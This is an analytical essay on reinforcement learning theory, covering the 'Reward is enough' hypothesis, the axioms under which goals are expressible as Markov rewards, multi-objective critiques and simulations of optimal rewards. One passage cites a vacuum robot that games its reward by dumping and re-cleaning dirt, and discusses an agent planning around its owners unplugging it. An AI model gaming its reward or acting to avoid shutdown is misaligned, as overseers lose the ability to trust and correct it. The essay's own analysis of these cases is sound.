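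In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that favor better actions but choose with some randomness. They proved that in a single environment, many different rewards lead such an agent to the same policy. They also proved that an observer who sees the agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, can work out the reward up to an added constant.

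This suggests a better version of the fitting claim, which is that a single stable reward fits an animal's behavior across many situations. Experiments could refute this by finding a pattern of choices that no such reward fits. A stable reward has to be allowed to vary with hunger, because a rat that has just eaten may ignore the seeds. The claim is still testable, because the Martian can predict this from the rat's feeding schedule. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in an essay also titled *Reward is not enough*, accepts that some function probably describes what a person wants, but he suspects that it may keep changing and doubts that it is worth looking for. If it changed in ways that nobody could predict, the claim would again be untestable.

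### Simple rewards in a rich world

The demand claim is also circular if a world counts as rich only when success in it takes intelligence, because the claim is then true by definition. To avoid this, one would have to measure richness separately, for example by how many different situations an agent meets or how much information it must store to predict what happens next.

The word "simple" is also ambiguous. A reward of 1 for each round pebble is simple to describe in English, but a device that can recognize round pebbles in any light is not simple to build. Silver and his co-authors also allow people to supply the reward, even for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. Glukhov objects that this brings human intelligence into the training. It does, and such a reward is not simple. But it doesn't follow that the inspector supplies the kitchen robot's abilities, because recognizing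 a clean kitchen is much easier than cleaning one.

Even in a rich world, an agent may be able to collect a simple reward with a simple trick. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The robot can ignore nearly all the people and objects in the house, however interesting they are.

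A defender can reply that the owners will soon unplug such a robot, so it would need to understand people in order to keep collecting its reward. The strength of this reply depends on the discount rate. If each step lasts a minute and the discount rate is 0.9, a reward an hour away has only 0.2 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the robot gains almost nothing by planning for its owners' return. At a rate of 0.9999, a reward a day away keeps 87 percent of its weight, and planning might well be worthwhile. The demand claim therefore requires a farsighted agent as well as a rich world.

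Some abilities may not serve any reward. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who warned against assuming that every feature of an organism evolved for a purpose. They compared features that did not to the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where its arches meet. Artists decorated the spandrels, but the spaces exist only because the architect chose arches. The human ability to prove theorems in topology may be a similar by-product, since it is very unlikely to have helped our distant ancestors get food. A defender can plausibly reply that it comes from more general abilities that did help, but this gives up the claim that *every* ability serves reward. "Reward is enough" says "most if not all" in some places and "all" in others, and by-products would contradict only the second version.

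### The example of bacteria

Bacteria live in the same natural world as people and reproduce extremely well without language, planning or social intelligence of the human kind. "Reward is enough" treats reproductive success as a possible reward, so bacteria look like a counterexample to the demand claim. Glukhov similarly points out that plants are the most successful organisms by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is an odd measure of reproductive success, and bacteria far outnumber plants, but the most intelligent organisms don't lead on either measure.

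One reply is that an agent's environment, in the technical sense, includes its body, so bacteria and people don't live in the same environment. A bacterium's body can sense and do very little. This is correct, but it means that a rich outside world isn't enough unless the agent also has a body that can take advantage of it.

Extra abilities can leave a bacterium with fewer descendants, because the machinery they require takes time to copy. Another reply overlooks this. It holds that bacteria do well but not as well as possible, since one that could foresee a course of antibiotics would presumably leave more descendants. In an invented example, an ordinary cell divides every hour, and a poison later kills half of its descendants. Another cell can detect and avoid the poison, but it takes two hours to divide because it has more to copy. After ten hours, the ordinary cell has 1,024 ÷ 2 = 512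 living descendants and the more capable cell has only 32, so a reward for reproduction can favor the simpler agent.

The best reply relies on an assumption in "Reward is enough" that every agent has limited capacity, such as a limited number of neurons. The best policy that a bacterium can carry out may involve no general intelligence, even if the best policy for an agent with a large brain involves a great deal. The demand claim should therefore apply only to agents with plenty of capacity, for which the benefits of thinking far outweigh the resources it uses. Researchers could test this by giving agents of increasing capacity the same simple reward in the same world. If specialized tricks that take little computation kept earning as much reward as general abilities did, even for the agents with the most capacity, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

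So the demand claim is very likely true for some simple rewards and some agents, but false if it covers all of them. Silver and his co-authors mostly write of "many" rewards, and bacteria are not a counterexample to that version. It is not known whether the claim holds for *most* simple rewards, and the answer depends partly on how one counts them.

### Whether trial and error can produce the abilities

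An agent may never learn an ability, even if it needs that ability to get a reward. If food is locked behind a door with a twenty-digit code, the agent has to know the code to eat, but wrong guesses give it no clue. At a million guesses a second, it would need about 1.6 million years on average to find the code. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificial environments, and their conjecture is only about what powerful agents will learn in complex ones.

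"Reward is enough" conjectures that powerful agents learning to maximize reward in complex environments could develop general intelligence. A single success could confirm this conjecture, but failures could not refute it, because a defender can always say that the agent wasn't powerful enough or the environment wasn't complex enough. It can be refuted only if someone specifies a learning method, an environment and an amount of experience. Experiments with trained AI systems test versions that specify all three.

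Roitblat offers a reason to expect failure. Rewards select among actions, so the actions must already exist. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. The argument holds for the mouse but is weaker for behavior in general, because an agent can combine a few basic actions in an enormous number of ways. With 26 letters and a space, a machine can type about 10¹⁴³ different strings of a hundred characters. In a sense, every sentence of that length is already available to it, yet writing a good one would still be an achievement. The objection does show that blind guessing won't work and that something has to direct the agent toward promising combinations.

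Roitblat argues that the designers usually provide this direction without giving themselves credit for it. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a method for searching through possible moves and a copy of itself to play against, yet they wrote that it learned from a blank slate. It never had to discover that players take turns or which actions count as moves. Behaviorists made a similar mistake with pigeons, which they trained to peck at a lighted key. Pigeons will peck at a lighted key in a dark box even without a reward, so they were easier to train than the theory alone could explain.

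Roitblat concludes that reward would have to work without such help to be "enough". This is too strict, because Silver and his co-authors explicitly allow for innate knowledge and don't expect reward to replace a learning algorithm. But Roitblat's examples still bear on how much of a system's ability comes from its reward. Researchers can test this by removing parts of the design while keeping the reward, or by changing the reward while keeping the design.

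Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied to Roitblat that neural networks have always eventually done what critics called conceptually impossible. That record is a good reason to distrust Roitblat's prediction that reinforcement learning can't produce a system that forms its own representations of problems. But it has no bearing on the charge of circularity, which isn't about what networks can do.

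### The hypothesis as a research program

"Reward is enough" can also be read as advice about how to do research. McGill University's slides call it "a thought experiment" about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching formulation of the problem. In the AIhub conversation, Sutton told Hanson that he loves the simplicity of a single number and will keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can. He also placed reinforcement learning at the most abstract of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation, which concerns what a system computes and why, rather than how.

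Scientists rarely test an idea this general by itself. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, rules out almost no motion until someone adds a law for a particular force, such as gravity. Reward maximization likewise rules out very little until someone specifies the reward, the environment and the agent's limits. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that one should judge a research program by what happens when its supporters add such details. He considered a program healthy if the additions led to new predictions that turned out to be correct, and failing if they only explained away the latest problem.

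A defender of the hypothesis might explain the nuts a squirrel abandons as insurance against theft. If that is right, squirrels should bury more nuts where thieves are common, and a biologist can check this. But if the defender never derives anything further from the explanation, the program has gained nothing.

It seems fairest to judge the general outlook of "Reward is enough" as a research program, but the paper's more definite claims should still be tested. The claim that maximizing a simple reward requires general abilities in a given world is an ordinary claim about that world, and it may be wrong. The program itself can also fail, since its advice to pursue a single objective would be bad if separate objectives for each ability kept producing more capable systems. But a program can be fruitful even when its most ambitious claim fails. Skinner's account of language persuaded few linguists,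 but the study of animal learning, the field in which he did his experiments, first led Sutton to reinforcement learning.

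## What theorems show about the goals a reward can express

Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximizing expected cumulative reward, is more a mathematical question than an experimental one. Whether a reward can express a goal depends mostly on how consistent the goal is and how much of the past can affect the reward.

### Preferences among lotteries

Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible histories with a probability for each, which is what a policy produces when chance affects the outcome. If A and B are lotteries, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which determines which histories are possible.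 The agent has to work out how to bring about one that the goal ranks highly.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for rational preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or likes them equally. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies it, but someone who has no view about how they compare does not. Transitivity requires that if a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple might pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with what she started with.

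Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1. Suppose two coins have the same chance of heads and both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the first coin. Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For someone who likes apples best and chocolate least, a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of chocolate might be as good as a certain banana.

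Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when a utility function u can assign each history a number so that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. In the fruit example, the utilities could be 10 for an apple, 7 for a banana and 0 for chocolate, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The four axioms are already enough to make the reward hypothesis true. Let h be the history so far, t the latest step (one observation and one action) and h·t the history with that step added. Then define the reward for the step as the utility it adds:

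r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the utility starts at 0 and is 2, 5 and 4 after the first three steps. If each reward is the change in utility, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4, the utility of the whole history. The rewards add up to the utility of the history in every case, because the intermediate utilities cancel. An agent that maximizes its expected total reward therefore maximizes its expected utility.

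Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial, and it does little more than rename the goal. Like the reward in the last section for following a given policy, this one may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it can take a complete memory of the past, which no limited agent or observer has. A more useful question is which goals can be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

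### When a reward needs no memory

For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery that begins with step t and continues with A, and let γ(t) be a number from 0 to 1 that can differ from one kind of step to another. The axiom requires that for all A, B and t,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

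The formula is complicated because it refers only to preferences. In terms of utility, it is much simpler:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before any two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). Suppose a restaurant dinner has a utility of 10, a sandwich has a utility of 4, and γ is 0.9 for an hour's wait. The dinner is better by 6 without the wait and by 5.4 with it. A step can shrink that difference, even to zero, as at the end of a game, but it can't reverse which future is better.

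The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that, for every step t and history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To prove the theorem, let the utility of the empty history be 0, and let r(t) be the utility of a history consisting only of step t. Applying the fifth axiom with h in place of A and the empty history in place of B gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the equation above. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted return. Conversely, subtracting the equation for t·B from the equation for t·A gives back the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

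The goal therefore determines the discount, so the designer does not choose it separately. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount from comparisons between lotteries. It finds the utility of taking each step once and of taking it twice in a row. If one cup of coffee has a utility of 10 and two in succession have a utility of 19, the reward for a cup is 10 and the discount is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9.

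The reward hypothesis in its Markov form holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behavior of someone pursuing it. That is a good answer when the violations are mistakes, but some look deliberate.

### Always going in the same direction

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had started from behavior instead. They imagined a designer who knows what she wants a learning agent to do and has to convey it with a Markov reward. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. The last form covers instructions such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point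 in under twenty". For each form, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them.

One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. A smaller version has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot patrols a building with a north room and a south room, joined by an east corridor and a west corridor. The state is the room the robot is in, and the actions are to go clockwise or counterclockwise, either of which takes it to the other room. Its owner wants it to keep circling the building in one direction, whichever that is, and not to pace back and forth along one corridor.

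There are four deterministic policies, and a Markov reward gives the robot one of four numbers. Let a and b be the rewards for leaving the north room clockwise and counterclockwise, and c and d the rewards for leaving the south room clockwise and counterclockwise. If the robot starts in the north room, its return under each policy is the following, multiplied by the same constant, 1/(1 − γ²):

- clockwise circuits: a + γc
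- counterclockwise circuits: b + γd
- pacing in the east corridor: a + γd
- pacing in the west corridor: b + γc

The returns of the two circuit policies add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the returns of the two pacing policies. If both circuit policies are optimal, both pacing policies must be optimal too, because they have the same average return and neither can do better than optimal. The owner can't even make both circuits better than both kinds of pacing, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same sum. The table shows this for two possible rewards, with γ = 0.9.

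| Policy | Return with 1 for each clockwise move | Return with 1 for each trip through the east corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise circuits | 10 | 5.26 |
| Counterclockwise circuits | 0 | 4.74 |
| Pacing in the east corridor | 5.26 | 10 |
| Pacing in the west corridor | 4.74 | 0 |

This task violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom because the first move reverses which move from the south room is better. Going clockwise from the south room is better than going counterclockwise after a clockwise move from the north room, but worse after a counterclockwise one.

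The task becomes easy if the state includes the robot's previous direction. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for anything else, including the first move. Either kind of circuit earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and pacing earns 0. The new reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others used the same kind of fix.

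Any goal that satisfies the first four axioms can be repaired this way if the state includes enough of the past, and how much is enough depends on the goal. The patrol needs only one remembered direction, but visiting two rooms equally often over a year would require a running count. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history and the result is the trivial one again.

The other kind of failure that Abel and colleagues found involves states the agent never reaches. Suppose Alice requires Bob to have a policy that would turn left in a room he never enters. No reward can distinguish that policy from one that would turn right there, since they produce identical histories. This seems a weak objection to the reward hypothesis, because a goal in the world normally concerns what happens. Someone might care whether a guard *would* accept a bribe that nobody ever offers, but that concerns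 the guard's character more than a goal the guard achieves.

Bowling and colleagues object more broadly to defining goals by behavior. If the goal is a policy, the agent achieves it by carrying out that policy, which leaves almost no role for the computation in McCarthy's definition. When a goal is defined by outcomes, the agent still has to find a policy that achieves them.

### Finding the reward when there is one

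Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each requirement, such as "policy 1 must do better than policy 2", is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so the algorithms can use linear programming to solve all the requirements together efficiently.

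For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If the optimal policy is acceptable, improving an unacceptable policy this way must at some point produce one of these neighbors, so ruling out the neighbors also rules out every other unacceptable policy. The algorithm needs rewards that can take any value. If Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem can become NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

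A reward that expresses a task in one environment may not express it in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two states and two actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This keeps the agent in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so the state that should have the higher reward differs between them, and no reward that depends only on the state can express the task in both.

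To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. A reward could make the acceptable policies better than the rest more often than it could make them all exactly optimal. These failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed cases. But the default environment has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and two of them picked at random usually have nothing in common that a person would want, so the experiment doesn't measure how often *sensible* goals are inexpressible.

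In a second experiment, a standard learning algorithm practiced on a grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 percent of moves slipped sideways. With the reward designed by Abel and colleagues' method, it quickly learned one of two very cautious policies they had chosen as acceptable. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it matched those policies slightly less closely over 50 runs, because that reward favors different behavior near the fire and not because the algorithm failed to learn.

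### Risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied goals that people actually have. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so its designer needs the reward to rank the other policies correctly too.

Risk aversion is one such goal. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total increases, such as the square root. For a single gamble, the reward can be the square root of the winnings, which is about 2.24 for the certain 5 and averages about 1.66 for the gamble. But suppose the agent wins 9 and then 16. The square root of the total is 5, whereas rewarding the square root of each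 win gives 3 + 4 = 7. The second win should earn a reward of 2, but it would earn 4 if the first win had been 0, so the right reward depends on what the agent has already won.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. If the discount rate is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Therefore, no Markov reward can turn a return into its square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility. The theorem counts trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment, and in some environments a designer who knows the layout can get around this limit.

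"Reward is enough" lists risk-averse utilities among the things a single number can represent. This is correct if the state includes the running total, but the theorem shows that it isn't correct in general otherwise.

Some attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1, and wants a high average total with a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 times the variance, the second policy is better. Bowling and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward can make that policy optimal if the first number is added to the state. But a variance penalty also violates independence, and extra memory can't fix that. With a penalty of 3 times the variance,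 a certain 2 is better than a certain 0. Replacing each with 0 half the time leaves the certain 0 unchanged but turns the certain 2 into an even chance of 2 or 0, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Its score is 1 − 3 = −2, so it is now worse than the certain 0.

The economist Maurice Allais found a similar pattern in people. Many would rather have a million dollars for certain than a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of one million. Replacing that million with nothing in both options gives the second choice, so independence requires the same preference in each. One can make these preferences fit the axiom by adding the regret of losing a sure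 million to the history, but if any violation can be explained by a feeling added afterward, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

Skalse and Abate also introduced modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a Markov reward can express this task by penalizing every state from which there is no way back. But they proved that no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. The designer needs to know where the dead ends are to write the reward, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments nobody has mapped. This is less of a problem if someone who knows the environment can supply the reward, since the designer then doesn't need to write it in advance.

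These results don't rule out machines that learn to achieve these goals. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for many risk-averse and multi-objective tasks and for some modal ones. These algorithms maximize something other than an ordinary sum of Markov rewards.

### One number or several

Suppose a hospital robot has two objectives, delivering supplies to ward A and delivering them to ward B. In a day it can make 10 deliveries to either ward alone, or 4 to each because it loses time traveling between them. If the hospital wants the worse-served ward to get as much as possible, the robot should serve both. But serving both never gives the highest weighted sum of the two delivery counts. With weights of w and 1 − w, the better one-ward plan always scores at least 5, while serving both scores 4.

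This is the main complaint of Vamplew and colleagues against "Reward is enough". "Reward is enough" had already argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that it is better to solve the general problem than a special case such as learning with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Skalse and Abate's first theorem supports them on the mathematics. It shows that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as a multi-objective goal only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. The result is related to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

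However, the robot could receive a single reward at the end of the day, equal to the number of deliveries to the worse-served ward. Serving both wards would then earn 4 and serving one would earn 0. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, accept that this can work, but they point out that the robot learns slowly because it gets no feedback until the evening, and that its state has to include how many deliveries it has made to each ward. They ask why an agent that needs those counts anyway should not learn from them directly.

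They also distinguish two goals that are easy to confuse. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose one ward, each ward gets 5 deliveries a day on average, but on any given day one of them gets nothing. A hospital that wants to raise the lower of the two wards' averages should prefer the coin toss, because serving both wards gives each only 4. If it cares instead about the worse-served ward each day, it should prefer to serve both, so that this ward gets 4 deliveries rather than none. The end-of-day reward expresses only the second goal. No single reward expresses the first, even with a perfect memory of the day, because that goal ranks a mixture of two plans above either plan alone, which violates independence.

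According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton said after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He is partly right, because an agent with several rewards still has to choose, so it must combine them in some way. If that way satisfies the five axioms, one Markov reward is enough. But his claim depends on the assumption that every reasonable way of combining objectives satisfies the axioms, and the hospital's concern for averages is not obviously unreasonable.

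Limits on averages cause the same problem. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking no more than one item a day on average. If it works slowly, it makes 4 deliveries a day and breaks nothing. If it works fast, it makes 10 deliveries and breaks 2 items, so only the slow plan is allowed. Now suppose there is an even chance that the robot will be switched off for the day. The fast plan then averages 5 deliveries and 1 breakage, so it is allowed and better than the slow plan. Someone who accepts independence will find this odd, because the robot plans to work fast but would have to slow down as soon as it learned that it would stay on. But a company with a thousand robots and a fixed budget for breakages might find it sensible.

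Absolute priorities violate continuity. If safety comes first and speed matters only between equally safe policies, no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest increase in risk. With finitely many policies to rank, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect as absolute priority. No weight is large enough when risk can vary continuously, because a gain in speed can always outweigh a small enough increase in risk.

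In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) considered several rewards, each with a minimum, and counted a policy as acceptable if its expected return meets every minimum. The patrol task then needs only two rewards. The robot gets 1 of the first and −1 of the second for each trip through the east corridor. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the first return must be between 2 and 8. In the table above, both circuits pass, with first returns of 5.26 and 4.74, and both kinds of pacing fail, with 10 and 0. Miura proved that suitable rewards and minimums exist for any division of deterministic policies into good and bad, provided that policies with identical visits are in the same group. The number of rewards needed is never more than the number of bad policies.

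The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that picks a direction at random in each room has an expected return of 5 from the first reward, so it passes the test while wandering aimlessly. Adding more Markov rewards would not help, because on average this robot leaves each room in each direction exactly as often as one that tosses a coin once and then walks circuits. A reward that can depend on the previous direction does distinguish the two robots, giving 4.5 to the first and 9 to the second. Adding rewards is therefore no substitute for adding memory, which the patrol needs.

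Vamplew and colleagues give another reason to keep objectives separate. An agent that has learned how each plan affects each ward can change its plan immediately when the hospital's priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the old combined reward has to learn again from the new one. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't affect which goals a reward can express.

### Values without a common scale

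Completeness may be the hardest axiom to defend. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has discussed whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

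A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, and a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. Someone indifferent between two jobs should choose whichever one offers an extra hundred dollars. A hundred dollars probably would not have settled Howard Raiffa's choice between Columbia and Harvard. If he preferred neither job, and a small bonus for either one would not have changed that, then he was not indifferent and his preferences were incomplete.

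A single reward can't represent this, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Adding memory doesn't help. Several rewards can, if one option counts as better only when it scores higher on all of them, but then the agent has no instruction for the remaining cases. Raiffa did choose in the end, so some complete ranking fits what he did. But many rankings fit it, and he had no reason to regard any one of them as what he had wanted all along. Whether this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads "well thought of". Either way, anyone who writes down a reward settles every such comparison, including ones that the person giving the instructions never made.

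*Three Dogmas* recommends that researchers know what the five axioms exclude and remain open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they give up rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this idea by comparing rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. On their account, the meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing.

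For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might give herself a point for each minute she improves on the previous day's time. If she loses no points for getting slower, she can collect the most by improving, slipping back and improving again. If she also loses a point for each minute she slips back, the gains and losses cancel and her original goal is unchanged.

Abel and Ho compare other languages for goals, including absolute priorities, limits on averages, formulas of temporal logic and small programs that compute rewards. Most of these can express goals that Markov rewards can't. With Markov rewards, efficient methods can break the problem into single steps, an advantage that Abel and Ho list absolute priorities as lacking. They also overstate the 2021 theorem by implying that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. An environment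 with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward there can pick out either action or both.

In all these languages, the goal is fixed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem given its assumptions, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behavior from the one the reward hypothesis was meant to describe.

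### What follows for the reward-is-enough hypothesis

The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns abilities, not the range of goals a reward can express, so these theorems don't by themselves prove or refute it. Precup and Singh, who wrote "Reward is enough" with two others, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that proved some tasks inexpressible. That paper leaves open whether reward can produce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

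The results do affect the argument from McCarthy's definition. If some goals violate the axioms, an agent that could maximize any reward still could not achieve every goal by maximizing a reward that expresses it. Defenders can narrow the claim to the many goals that satisfy the axioms, or count algorithms for other kinds of goals as reinforcement learning. The second option makes "solving reinforcement learning" a larger task than maximizing a single number.

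The theorems also limit one way of defending the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Giving the reward a longer memory lets it express more goals but also makes it more complicated. A reward that depends on a year of records therefore does not support the claim that general abilities arise from *simple* rewards.

The hypothesis covers *all* intelligence, so it would be undermined if real agents had goals that no single reward could represent. Their abilities might all be useful, but not for maximizing one quantity. Vamplew and colleagues believe that people and animals have such goals, though they accept that a single reward is enough to explain knowledge, learning and imitation. Their argument about language is less convincing. They argue that someone who wants to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust has conflicting objectives. But trust makes later persuasion easier, so a farsighted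 agent with a single reward would also have a reason to protect it. To show that one reward isn't enough, they would need evidence that a creature's preferences violate the axioms, and a conflict between two desires doesn't show that.

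## Simulations of where reward functions come from

The theorems show which goals a reward can express, but not why an agent has one reward rather than another. Explaining intelligence by reward also requires explaining why natural selection, which favors squirrels that leave more descendants, produced squirrels that work for food. Researchers have studied this question with simulated creatures because they can change a creature's reward and rerun its whole life.

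### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the designer's objective, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward the agent learns from during that life. In nature, the objective would be reproductive success, or fitness. They defined the optimal reward r* as

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)], with M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

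Here A is an agent with a particular learning method and limitations, and A(r) is that agent learning from the reward r. The agent acts in an environment M, drawn from a distribution P of environments, and produces a history h. The designer's objective F gives the history a score, such as the number of meals eaten. E averages the scores over the environments and over chance events within them, and argmax picks the reward with the highest average from the set R of candidates.

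Suppose one reward leads an agent to eat 10 meals in a dry environment and 2 in a wet one, while another leads it to eat 7 in either. If the two environments are equally common, the second reward is better, with an average of 7 meals against 6. If 80 percent of environments are dry, the first is better, with an average of 8.4 meals against 7. The best reward therefore depends on where the agents live and, because the formula includes A, on how they learn.

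Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call this the optimal reward problem. They note that reward ordinarily both evaluates an agent's behavior and guides it, and that a designer can use a different function for each purpose. The candidates for guiding the agent include the designer's objective itself, so the best candidate trivially does at least as well as that objective. The experiments are informative because they show which other reward can do better, and by how much.

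### Thirst and boxes

In the first experiment, an agent spent 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The objective was to eat as often as possible. Drinking didn't count toward the objective, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

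The winning reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one also penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered, since some agents with other reward functions spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually have learned the same behavior, because drinking makes eating possible and so acquires a high value. But it would have had to learn this again in every lifetime. Because the connection between drinking and eating was the same in every environment, the search could build it into the reward, but each agent still had to learn the locations of food and water, which varied.

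The winning reward also gave 1.0 for having just eaten while thirsty and only 0.5 for having just eaten while not thirsty, but agents were so rarely in either state that the difference probably meant little. Part of what made a reward good had nothing to do with food or water. A reward that was positive for eating and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the agent's first estimates, which were all close to zero. If ordinary steps bring a slightly negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change how soon a learner finds the best policy, even though it doesn't change what the best policy is here.

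*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller account of an experiment with two boxes in different corners of the same grid. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. The box then has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. The objective is again the number of meals. The table compares the best of about 54,000 rewards with the best food-only reward, for lives of 10,000 steps.

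| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best food-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
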